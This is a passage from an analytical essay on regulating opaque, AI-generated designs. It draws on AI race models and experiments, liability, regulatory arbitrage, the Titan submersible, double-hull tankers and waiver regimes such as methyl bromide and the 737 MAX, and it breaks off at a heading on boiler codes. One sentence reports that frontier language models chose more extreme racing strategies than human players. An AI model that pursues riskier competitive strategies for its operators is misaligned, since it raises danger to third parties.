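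Reducing the performance a firm must give up for safety gives it less reason to break a rule, but may not lower risk. According to Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web tool from a model by Trager and four co-authors, firms may respond to a breakthrough that makes a given level of performance safer by choosing riskier, higher-performing systems, and competition can cancel the whole improvement. The exception is a firm already working at a level where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Its risk falls because it can't trade the extra safety for more performance.

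AI tools that explain strange circuits could lead firms to generate even stranger ones. A rule requiring reviewers to understand every design would limit this, because firms could only build designs that reviewers could follow with the tools' help. Without such a rule, firms could use the whole gain from better tools to improve performance.

### How people play the game

The models assume that players calculate well, and few researchers have checked how people behave in such a race. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and co-authors, sets out a simpler game. Developers who follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and move more slowly than those who skip them. A developer who skips the procedures risks a setback, which becomes more likely the more often they do so and hurts only that developer.

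Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a version of this in an online game, analysing the choices of 338 participants. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival it earned 2.4 instead of 1, and against an unsafe rival 2 instead of 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, which tied players shared. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Playing unsafe in half the rounds halved that chance.

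Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play significantly safer than those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

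The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, and those behind less safely, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Both patterns were found by exploring the data afterwards, and the paper warns against reading them as cause and effect.

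The scoring may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of average length, nine rounds, a single unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always played safe, and even in the 90% group that move carried only a 10% chance of a setback. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma above, two unsafe players also earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, leaving setbacks aside, so they had less reason to regret racing. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much more safely people would have played alone.

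How players respond to a rival's last move is still useful evidence, because it resembles the retaliation that the repeated game depends on. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 90%, with strong selection for the more successful strategies, the players who did best began safely and then copied their rival. At 60%, those who began unsafely and then copied did best. Copying can therefore protect a rule or help destroy it, depending on how the first few firms behave.

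It may also matter whether a person or a language model is choosing. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did. A firm that let such a model set its strategy might therefore behave differently from the human participants.

### Liability and customers

Many experts share the modellers' concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. On average, they gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, the figure fell below 10%. These are opinions about AI races in general, but they suggest that the experts think policy can reduce the pressure.

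One way to reduce it is liability, which raises L. Suppose an opaque design has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, so the expected harm, h, is $200 million. A firm that had to pay for all of that harm would give up a $50 million gain from the design even without inspections. Liability also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model care only about lost profits, and that restraint would be easier if firms also bore any of society's losses.

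Liability is limited by what a firm has to lose. If the firm in this example is worth $500 million, its expected loss is 1% of that, or $5 million. L is then only 2.5%, so the firm will build the design. Claimants would also have to show that the design caused the harm, which is harder when nobody understands how the design works. Liability is therefore much better at deterring ordinary failures than the rare disasters that motivate the restriction.

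Customers can punish a firm faster than a court can. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a version of Han's game in which firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but nobody adopts a firm's product if it is found to have ignored safety. Suppose the market is worth 100, safety costs 10, and an unsafe firm moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one. Against a safe rival, a safe firm earns 50 − 10 = 40, while an unsafe firm earns 60 if nobody finds out. Once the chance of exposure reaches one in three, the unsafe firm's expected earnings fall to 40 and it loses its advantage.

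Buyers of machinery often care about reliability, and they have a commercial reason to prefer inspectable designs because opaque ones are hard to repair. But customers react to problems that they notice and that affect them. People who buy a garage fusion generator get cheap power and have no complaint. Their neighbours, who didn't choose the generator, bear the risk that someone will turn it into a bomb.

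### Whether states gain by dropping rules

A government might relax a restriction for all its firms because it fears falling behind another country. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a national security strategy. He rejects the three assumptions it depends on: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.

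Abiri argues that leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. This is a good argument against dropping a rule that merely delays development, but a weaker one against dropping a design-space restriction, which forbids the finished product. A country that keeps the restriction may get hold of its rival's superior turbine design within months, but it still can't build the turbine until its reviewers understand it or the design has a record of use. Its disadvantage therefore lasts as long as the rule does. The narrowing gap is also weak evidence of what happens when one country holds back, since companies in both countries were pushing ahead at the time.

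Abiri points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and the comparison is imperfect. Carmakers can choose how to meet an emissions limit, whereas a design-space restriction rules out some of the options. The restriction might still encourage engineers to search harder for good inspectable designs, but it reduces performance where the best design is one that nobody can follow.

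Abiri's argument about security is more persuasive. He argues that removing safeguards makes it easier for adversaries and small groups to obtain tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing towards artificial general intelligence makes opponents more likely to race, and concludes that racing is not in a country's own interest. If this is right, the table above has the wrong numbers for states. Suppose breaking the rule alone is worth 2 instead of 5, because the state that breaks it is also exposed to the danger. A state that expects its rival to comply would then comply too, even without a threat of retaliation. It would break the rule only if it expected its rival to do so.

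Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a slowdown if every competitor joined in. Such statements are easy to make, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

A state has more reason than a firm to weigh the harm, since many of the victims would be its own citizens. But once plans for a dangerous machine are online, those citizens face much the same danger no matter which country's engineers published them. A state that keeps its restriction while a rival drops it would lose performance and gain little protection.

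## Moving to a weaker jurisdiction

A firm can avoid a design-space restriction without breaking it by moving the restricted work to a country that has no such rule. This is regulatory arbitrage, and it can happen even if no government lowers its standards. Firms in the first country to adopt a general restriction could move their work almost anywhere else.

The move pays if

E > M + S

where E is the extra yearly profit from an opaque design in the markets that still accept it, M is the yearly cost of having moved, and S is the yearly profit lost in markets that refuse the design. Suppose an engine maker would earn an extra $40 million from an opaque engine, and moving the work costs $5 million. If every country still buys the engine, S is zero and the firm moves. If its home market refuses the engine and the firm loses $60 million of profit there, it stays.

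### Three things a firm can move

A firm's cheapest move is to run the generator abroad. Engineers in a country with a restriction can send a specification to a subsidiary elsewhere, which can use an unrestricted generator and return a design file the same afternoon. The firm's factories, staff and customers stay where they were, so M is close to zero. If the home country regulates only generators, S is also zero, because the firm can build from the imported file and sell the product at home. Customs officers don't inspect email, and a drawing doesn't necessarily show which system produced it.

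A rule on the generator alone is therefore the easiest to escape, although it is the only kind that acts before dangerous plans exist. A rule on the design file is harder to escape because a domestic certifier can examine a foreign file as closely as a local one.

Building the product abroad costs more because the firm needs a plant, suppliers and trained workers, and only a few plants in the world can make the most advanced chips. If the firm wants to sell at home, it also has to bring the product through customs, where the government can refuse it. But inspectors have to recognise an opaque design to refuse it, and they can't tell a strange amplifier from an ordinary one inside a sealed phone.

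The cost of operating abroad depends on whether customers need the machine nearby. A floating wind turbine that supplies Portugal has to be near Portugal. But a company could run an opaque reactor in another country, smelt aluminium with the power and sell the metal at home. A rule that kept the reactor out of the home market wouldn't cover the metal. Some operators can even look for a more lenient regulator without leaving the country, as American reactor developers can by choosing between nuclear authorities.

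### Whether standards fall

Researchers have mostly not found the race to the bottom that many people expect from regulatory arbitrage, in which one government relaxes its rules to attract firms, others follow to keep theirs, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they wanted. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviews work on labour rules, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking. It argues that a race requires firms to move across borders in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. More often, governments respond to political pressure at home, and standards continue to differ from place to place. Where rules do converge, it is usually because governments have copied each other or agreed to harmonise.

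Even if governments rarely compete to weaken their rules, firms can still avoid restrictions by moving. A country can host a design generator even if its government has never thought about them and did nothing to attract one. Generators also move more easily than most of what Carruthers and Lamoreaux's review covers. Relocating a steelworks is expensive, while moving a generator is more like changing the state in which a company is registered, which takes some paperwork and leaves the business where it was.

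Some pressures make standards converge without weakening them. In *The Race to the Middle*, the legal scholar William Magnuson argues that American states tend to adopt mainstream rules, partly because companies want rules they already know and partly because rules that work together are more useful to everyone. A state that stays in the mainstream also runs less risk of federal intervention. That last reason doesn't apply to competition between countries, because no world government can intervene in the same way.

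Trade can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel argued this in *Trading Up* (1995), a study of consumer and environmental rules. He named this the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car emissions others later adopted. In a review of the book, Shannon Mitchell describes the effect as high standards in one country causing its trading partners to raise theirs. Mitchell adds that theory alone can't determine whether trade will raise or lower standards, because another political effect pushes them down.

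Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) explains how the European Union exports its rules without negotiating with other governments. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and it may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to run two product lines. For this to happen, the regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It also has to regulate something that can't easily leave, such as a consumer market, whereas capital may move when rules tighten. Finally, the company must have a reason not to divide its production.

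Critics of the Brussels effect don't deny that it spreads EU rules abroad, but they object to how it does so. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) that the EU uses access to its market to impose rules on people who had no say in them, with little regard for local conditions. This is a fair complaint about legitimacy, and a design-space restriction that spread the same way would face it too.

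AI may weaken Bradford's last condition. Suppose a firm sells ten million chips a year in countries with a restriction and ten million elsewhere, where an opaque version would earn an extra $2 per chip. Selling that second version would bring in an extra $20 million a year. If designing, testing and manufacturing it separately costs $30 million a year, the firm will sell the inspectable chip everywhere, and the restriction will spread without any new law. If AI cuts that cost to $10 million, the firm will sell both versions. The Princeton group's amplifier generator can already produce both styles, so the second design costs little, but the firm still has to pay for separate fabrication and testing.

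On this evidence, standards are most likely to fall when firms can move cheaply without losing their customers and governments compete to host them. Standards tend to hold when moving is expensive, or when governments care more about domestic voters than about foreign firms. They rise when a strict government controls a market that firms need and a separate version for other markets isn't worth making.

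### The Titan

The submersible Titan, owned by the American company OceanGate, carried paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic although no regulator had approved its design. Its pressure hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, whereas deep-diving submersibles normally have a sphere of steel or titanium. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing all five people on board.

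People designed the Titan submersible, and its shape was fairly simple, but the design was unconventional. It was also not inspectable in the relevant sense, because nobody had the information to trace its hazards. In *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026), the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that OceanGate never checked whether the finished cylinder had the properties assumed in the design. The company therefore didn't know how long the hull would stay safe over repeated dives.

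OceanGate could have asked a classification society to review Titan's hull, but it chose to avoid the delay. In a 2019 blog post titled "Why Isn't Titan Classed?", the company acknowledged that classing helps to ensure that vessels meet accepted standards. But it objected that approval of new designs often took years, and called bringing outsiders up to speed "an anathema to rapid innovation".

In August 2019 OceanGate began to register the first version of the Titan in the Bahamas. The Bahamian authorities replied that a submersible had to be classed to operate in their waters. The company did not pursue the application and never registered the Titan anywhere.

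The gap was in Canada, a rich country with a large maritime regulator. From 2021 to 2023, the expeditions left from St John's, Newfoundland, with Canadian support ships. Port inspectors give high priority to vessels without a flag, but the Titan came and went on the deck of a Canadian ship or under tow, and it never appeared on their list. The regulator, Transport Canada, regarded it as cargo. A 2005 policy required passenger submersibles to be classed, but it covered only domestic voyages, and few people in the department knew of it.

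In July 2021 an observer from Canada's fisheries department joined a mission and noted that no regulator had approved the Titan, that few crewed submersibles used its hull material, and that OceanGate carried no insurance. The observer reported this to the department, which, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, held information about the Titan that Transport Canada did not have.

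The United States had its own chances to intervene. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that OceanGate evaded scrutiny by creating and exploiting confusion about which rules applied. The company had designated its earlier submersibles as research vessels, which brought little or no inspection, while carrying paying customers it called "mission specialists". In 2018 a whistleblower complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which did not investigate in time. The investigators thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply or to give up its Titanic plans.

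The Titan dived in international waters, but the investigators thought American law still applied to it. They listed its lack of a passenger-vessel certificate among the possible violations they would have referred for enforcement if OceanGate had still been in business. There was a penalty, but almost no chance that anyone would impose it.

It is hard to say how much the missing oversight contributed to the deaths. The U.S. Coast Guard investigators mainly blamed OceanGate's engineering, maintenance and management, and treated weak regulation as a contributing cause. They also noted that OceanGate failed to act on sensor data showing a change in the hull's behaviour after a dive in 2022. A classification society could have refused to class the hull, but OceanGate could still have dived because no authority required the society's approval.

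An overly strict rule can also encourage arbitrage. People in the submersible industry told the investigators that the Coast Guard's depth limit of 150 feet for inspected passenger submersibles was stifling new operations in American waters and might give companies like OceanGate a reason to operate outside the rules. The Titanic lies about 3,800 metres down, more than 80 times as deep. The investigators recommended reviewing the guidance that contains the limit and creating a clear route to certification for new designs. A design-space restriction would need a similar route, because a firm with no lawful way to get a strange design approved has more to gain by leaving.

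The proposed reforms tie the rules to things an operator can't easily leave behind. The Coast Guard investigators want any submersible that an American company makes, owns or operates to meet approved construction standards wherever it dives, if it carries anyone besides its owner. *Marine transportation safety investigation M23A0169* (2026), the Canadian board's summary, recommends that any crewed submersible working with a Canadian support ship be required to follow the guidelines of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Those guidelines date from 2001 and are binding only if a country writes them into its own law. The US National Transportation Safety Board wants the IMO to make them mandatory, gCaptain reports.

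### Double-hull tankers

The IMO did adopt a mandatory design rule for oil tankers, after the United States imposed its own. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls. A double hull leaves an empty space between the sea and the cargo tanks, so an accident can tear the outer skin without releasing oil. According to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), the act phased out older ships by age and size, and from 2010 it excluded single-hull tankers of 5,000 gross tons or more, with some exceptions until 2015.

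An owner could still build a single-hull tanker in any shipyard and register it in any country, but would eventually be unable to bring it into an American port. Few owners could ignore that restriction, because about 40% of the oil shipped worldwide moved through American waters, roughly 600 million of 1,500 million tons a year, according to an earlier National Academies study.

International rules followed in 1992, when the IMO amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to require double hulls or approved alternatives across the whole international fleet by 2023 at the latest. Double-hull ships made up 4% of the world's tanker fleet in 1990 and 10% in 1994. In 1998 the National Research Council expected nearly all tankers to have double hulls by about 2020.

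The American law barred old single-hull ships from American trade, but on its own it would have moved some of the danger elsewhere, because owners could have kept the ships working on other routes. The MARPOL treaty mattered because it forced single-hull tankers in international trade to retire at age 30. This fits Carruthers and Lamoreaux's finding that rules usually converge because governments agree to harmonise them.

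A double-hull tanker cost 9 to 17% more to build than a single-hull one, and 5 to 13% more to operate and maintain. The council estimated that replacing the world's fleet of about 3,000 tankers with double-hull ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with single hulls. The difference came to about 10 cents a barrel, roughly a tenth of the cost of transport. Transport made up 5 to 10% of the delivered cost of oil, so double hulls raised that cost by 0.5 to 1%. An owner who refused to buy one would have saved about a tenth of the freight cost on other routes but lost the American trade.

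Spill records are weak evidence of whether the rule worked in its early years. Less oil spilled from vessels in American waters from 1991 to 1995 than in earlier five-year periods, and no tanker or barge there spilled more than a million gallons. But the law didn't force any single-hull ship to retire until 1995, so the National Research Council concluded that the double-hull rule could not have caused the drop. It credited several other changes, including greater liability for spills, better inspection and more careful owners.

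The case for double hulls therefore rested mainly on calculation. The council's models showed that a well-designed double hull would greatly reduce the expected spill from a collision or grounding. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* reports a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have cut the Exxon Valdez spill by up to 60%. An earlier National Research Council study of 17 tanker designs, however, found that no design was best in every kind of accident, although the double hull was among those offering the best value, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991).

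Some shipbuilders met the rule but lost part of its benefit by leaving out the lengthwise walls that divide the cargo space, so that each tank ran the full width of the ship. The council calculated that such a ship would spill, on average, about twice as much in an accident as a double-hull tanker with those walls. In the worst accidents it would do worse than an older single-hull ship. Some of these ships could also become unstable while loading or unloading. More than half of the smaller double-hull tankers then in service (under 160,000 deadweight tons) had this layout, which complied with the international rules in force in July 1997. The rule required a second hull but did not specify the internal layout, much as an optimiser's objective leaves out attributes that people care about. Market access could spread a badly specified design-space restriction around the world as easily as a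 good one.

The American law also had a gap that let single-hull tankers unload offshore until 2015, either at a deepwater port or in lightering areas, where a large ship transfers its oil to smaller ones. MARPOL allowed some old tankers to trade until they were 30 if they limited the oil in selected tanks, so that water would flow in through a hole before oil flowed out. Together, the two provisions almost cancelled the American age limits for large single-hull ships that could use both. Meanwhile, Japan and South Korea were discouraging older tankers from their ports, which the council thought might send more of them to the United States, even though it had led the way on double hulls.

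### What the operator needed

Tanker owners needed to use American ports, and the United States required their ships to have double hulls to enter. OceanGate needed a harbour, a support ship and permission to bring its submersible, the Titan, into Canada. Canada controlled the harbour, could set conditions for Canadian ships, and granted import permits in 2021 and 2022. It could have used any of these to require a classification society to certify the Titan, but it did not. Control over something an operator needs therefore helps only if the regulator makes access conditional on following the rule and officials check compliance.

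Other differences between the cases probably mattered too. There were only about 3,000 tankers, and an inspector can confirm that a ship has two hulls. Inspecting the outside of a chip doesn't reveal whether anybody understands its circuit, so a port or customs check would have to rely on a certificate from someone who had examined the design file. The double hull was also cheap compared with the cargo it protected. If an opaque engine were 30% more efficient, a country that refused it would give up far more than 10 cents a barrel, and its own industries might press it to allow the engine.

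The United States also had a direct reason to act, since oil spilled in its waters washes up on its beaches. The Titan endangered the people inside it, and few others had a reason to demand an inspection. The harm from an opaque design may instead fall on a third country that neither made nor bought the product. That country can close its market, but this won't protect it from a weapon built elsewhere.

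Withholding market access works best against firms that want to sell openly. An airliner maker needs certification, airports and insurance in dozens of countries, and losing one large market could cost it more than an opaque design would bring in. Somebody who downloads plans for a garage fusion generator and builds it from ordinary parts needs none of these. For that person, S is zero, M is the time needed to download a file, and a home-country restriction would have to rely on controlling the parts or materials.

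## Waivers and exemptions

A firm that can neither break a design-space restriction cheaply nor leave the territory it covers may ask for a waiver. Almost every technical rule allows for waivers, because its writers can't foresee every case. A rule may require a part that nobody makes any more, or block a safer machine that didn't exist when the rule was written. Having no lawful way to depart from a rule is also risky, as the submersible industry's complaints about the Coast Guard's 150-foot limit suggest. But if a regulator grants enough waivers, even a strict rule will bind hardly anyone.

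### The parts of a waiver

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, has an unusually explicit procedure for exemptions. Under the *General Rulemaking Procedures* in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), any person or company may petition for one. The applicant must explain how the exemption would benefit the public and show either that it wouldn't harm safety or that it would provide at least as much safety as the rule does. An applicant who chooses the first safety test can compare the design with aircraft already flying instead of with the rule's fixed benchmark.

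Some waivers don't have to preserve safety. The eCFR also allows the FAA to exempt small airports from firefighting equipment rules if compliance would be unreasonably costly, burdensome or impractical. That may be sensible for an airport with few passengers, but allowing waivers on the same ground would defeat a design-space restriction, since nearly every applicant would be applying because of the cost.

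The FAA normally publishes a summary of each petition, allows about 20 days for comments and puts its decision in a public docket. It can skip the summary and comments for good cause, and one factor it considers is whether it has already granted an identical exemption. The first applicant may therefore face public scrutiny that later ones avoid. This saves time, but it also makes it easy for one exception to become many. An exemption covers only the United States unless the applicant requests wider coverage, and other countries may still refuse the aircraft.

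When the FAA's rules don't adequately cover a novel or unusual feature, the agency can write a special condition, which is an extra rule for that one design. This would suit a strange machine better than an exemption, because it adds requirements instead of removing them. But whoever writes the rule must first know what hazards the feature brings.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide gas into soil to kill pests before planting, and millers use it to fumigate buildings. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, industrial countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses".

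The treaty's members agreed in 1997 that a use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Countries also had to use up suitable stockpiles, limit emissions and show they were working on substitutes.

Users had to justify their exemptions again every year. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the agency collected applications, the government chose which to put forward, and the treaty's members authorised uses and amounts. The agency then issued a rule allowing production. A round took up to three years, so growers had to apply well before they knew which substitutes would be on sale. An expert panel, TEAP, assesses the requests in public reports such as *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations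 for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024).

The resulting permissions were specific. For 2006, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists 4.17 tonnes for flour mills in Belgium, 199 kilograms for antique structures and furniture, and 35 kilograms for electronic equipment.

The exemptions were large at first. In March 2004 the members agreed to more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and they added more later that year, according to Down To Earth (2004). For 2006 they agreed to over 11,700 tonnes, plus 3,000 provisionally. The United States had the biggest share. In *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), the Pesticide Action Network put the US exemption for 2005 at about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of its 1991 level, and complained that American consumption would rise in the year of the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), growers sought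 exemptions, some treaty members resisted them, and chemical companies foresaw no effective substitute for every use in the near term.

The exemptions shrank after 2005, though the figures at the time could reasonably have suggested that they had defeated the ban. The American allowance fell to about 3,200 tonnes for 2010, 560 for 2013 and 235 for 2016, a drop of more than 97%, and the United States then stopped requesting exemptions. A few small uses lasted longer elsewhere, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists a decision on exemptions for 2025, twenty years after the deadline.

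It is hard to say how much of the decline came from the yearly review, because growers would have switched to some of the substitutes anyway. The treaty doesn't cap the use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods against pests, or require members to justify that use each year, and it has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year. The comparison is rough, since importing countries often insist on the gas, but it suggests that the review and the caps had some effect.

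One weakness of the test of alternatives is that the people who know most about possible substitutes are often those seeking an exemption, and a grower who finds a good substitute loses the exemption. The treaty therefore made research on alternatives a condition of granting one. A firm applying to use an opaque AI design would likewise have little reason to search hard for an inspectable one unless the regulator required it.

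### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings caused an automated system to push their noses down. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required newly certified airliners to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing was still developing the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which had an older alerting system and could keep it only if the FAA certified them by the end of 2022.

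Neither aircraft was ready, and in December 2022 Congress relaxed the requirement. According to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*, this prevented the possible cancellation of both programmes. Boeing had resisted the new alerting system because it wanted the same one in every MAX. A shared system served Boeing's commercial interest, but it could also be safer, since pilots who move between versions may respond faster to alerts they know.

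According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the alerting requirement now covers only designs whose makers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which leaves out the MAX 7 and MAX 10. In return, every MAX must have two improvements: a "synthetic" system that supplements two physical sensors with a third source of data on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

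Congress got something valuable in this exchange, because the 2020 rule would have done nothing for the MAX 8s and 9s already in service. The weakness was that Congress tied the deadlines for the improvements to the MAX 10's certification. New aircraft must have the improvements from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and existing aircraft can't fly without them from three years after, so every delay to the MAX 10 also postponed the deadline for repairing the rest of the fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Airlines may therefore fly unmodified aircraft for almost seven years after Congress relaxed the rule.

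Boeing withdrew its request for a safety waiver for the 737 MAX 7's engine anti-ice system, which blows hot air onto the front of the engine housing. That part is carbon composite, whereas on earlier 737s it was metal. If pilots leave the system on for more than five minutes in dry air, the composite can overheat and break apart under some conditions, and the debris could pierce the cabin. This had never happened in flight, according to CBS News' *Boeing withdraws request for safety waiver for the 737 Max 7*. In August 2023 the FAA let the MAX 8 and 9 keep flying as long as pilots observed the five-minute limit.

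The MAX 7 still had to meet every safety rule to be certified, so Boeing asked for an exemption until 31 May 2026 while it designed a fix. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023) appeared on 4 December and gave the public until 26 December to comment.

Boeing argued that the MAX 7 would be as safe as the MAX 8 and 9, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. But those aircraft had the same flaw, so the comparison showed only that the MAX 7 would be no worse. A union of American Airlines pilots objected that nobody should rely on a pilot's memory to prevent a catastrophe. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024), who chaired the subcommittee on aviation safety, made the same objection in a letter to the FAA and added that an exemption would weaken Boeing's incentive to fix the system.

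The FAA had at first seemed likely to approve the petition, perhaps as early as January 2024. On 5 January, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. The accident had nothing to do with ice, but it drew attention to all of Boeing's requests. Boeing withdrew the petition on 29 January, five days after Duckworth's letter. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 with a redesigned anti-ice system and an updated alerting system.

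In September 2023 the FAA granted an exemption that attracted less attention, excusing the MAX 7's stall-management computer from rules on lightning and radiation, FlightGlobal reports. A failure could have been catastrophic, but Boeing judged it "not a practical possibility" and the FAA agreed. The exemption barred any MAX 7 from flying after 1 March 2027 without corrected software. Boeing later gave up the exemption as unnecessary, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing Pulls Request For Safety Exemption, Decides To Make Planes Safer Instead*. Publicity is at most part of the reason the two requests ended differently, since only the anti-ice exemption relied on pilots remembering to turn something off. But without the January accident, Boeing might well have received both exemptions.

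### Judging a design nobody can follow

Boeing and the FAA knew what could go wrong with the anti-ice system and could argue about how likely it was. A firm that wants a waiver for an opaque design can't describe the design's hidden faults, so there is nothing definite to argue about. The applicant is also asking to skip the review that was supposed to provide the safety, so the usual test of equal safety becomes circular unless the evidence comes from somewhere else.

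One possible source is a record of use. If a machine fails at random at a rate of p per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−pn). This is about 5% when pn = 3. A clean record of n hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

p = 3/n

In January 2025 Boeing requested another temporary exemption for the stall-management computer, this time from stricter software requirements. Boeing cited over 270 million flight hours with no reported operational problems caused by the unit, according to FlightGlobal, but a pilots' union still objected. A perfect record of that length can't exclude a failure rate of one every 90 million hours. Demonstrating Bloomfield and Rushby's target for the most critical systems, less than one failure in a billion hours, would take three billion hours without a failure, about eleven times the number Boeing cited.

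A new design has no record. A regulator could let a firm build one through a trial, but a thousand machines running day and night for a year would log only 8.8 million hours. Even if none failed, that would only rule out failures more frequent than one every 2.9 million hours. The record would also miss misuse like that in the garage fusion example.

A regulator could instead limit the damage a design can do, even if reviewers don't understand how it works. An unfamiliar engine, for example, can't release more energy than its fuel contains, so a small tank and a remote test site limit the harm from an explosion. This approach works for hazards that depend on a quantity somebody can measure and control. It is little help with a molecule that might be toxic in minute doses, or a chip that might leak secrets.

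As in the methyl bromide test, reviewers could ask whether there is an adequate alternative, a question they can answer without understanding the opaque design. An independent team could take the same specification and search for the best inspectable design, perhaps with a generator set to a conventional style, like the Princeton group's. If the team's design came within a few percent of the opaque design's performance, the regulator could refuse the waiver without having to judge the opaque design. If the team failed, the applicant would have shown a need for the opaque design but would still have to show that it was safe.

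### Keeping exceptions rare

An end date limits how many waivers are in force at once. If a regulator grants 20 a year and each lasts three years, 60 are in force at any time. If they never expire, there are 400 after two decades. Automatic renewal has the same effect as no expiry, so it mattered that methyl bromide users had to prove their case again each year. A calendar date is also safer than a deadline that depends on the applicant's own progress, like the MAX retrofit deadlines.

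An expiry date on a waiver works only if somebody can undo what the waiver allowed. Airlines can replace software in a few hundred aircraft, but nobody is likely to replace a chip sealed inside ten million phones or remove published plans from the internet. A waiver from a design-space restriction would therefore have to limit the firm to a stated number of machines at named sites and forbid it to release the design file.

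A cap on waivers adds a limit on their total number to the review of each case. Without one, a regulator may approve a thousand opaque designs that each look acceptable and never consider their combined effect. Caps matter more when AI can write the applications, because a firm could then submit hundreds with little effort. Under a cap, firms would have to compete for waivers, and each would have a reason to point out weaknesses in its rivals' applications. Pressure would then shift to the cap, which a government can raise.

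Publication gave pilots and a senator the chance to oppose the anti-ice exemption. But it reveals only what people declare, so it could not have exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, another chemical that the Montreal Protocol bans. Publishing a dangerous design in full would also undermine the restriction on it. A regulator could instead publish the applicant's name, the reasons, the number of machines and the end date, and keep the plans confidential. The FAA does something similar with trade secrets in public comments, keeping them in a separate file with a note in the docket. Limited disclosure would be harder for military designs, because a government that exempted its own weapons programmes might want to hide even the number of waivers.

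## Gradual relaxation of a margin

The people who write a rule can also loosen it for everyone, a little at a time, until the original protection is gone even though nobody decided to give it up. Boilers and pressure vessels (closed containers that hold gas or liquid under pressure) are an unusually clear case because their safety margin is a single number, so engineers can add up the changes to it.

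The number comes from a code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. ASME began work on a code in 1911 and published the 114-page first edition in 1915. According to ASME, 49 American states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law.

### From 5 to 3.5

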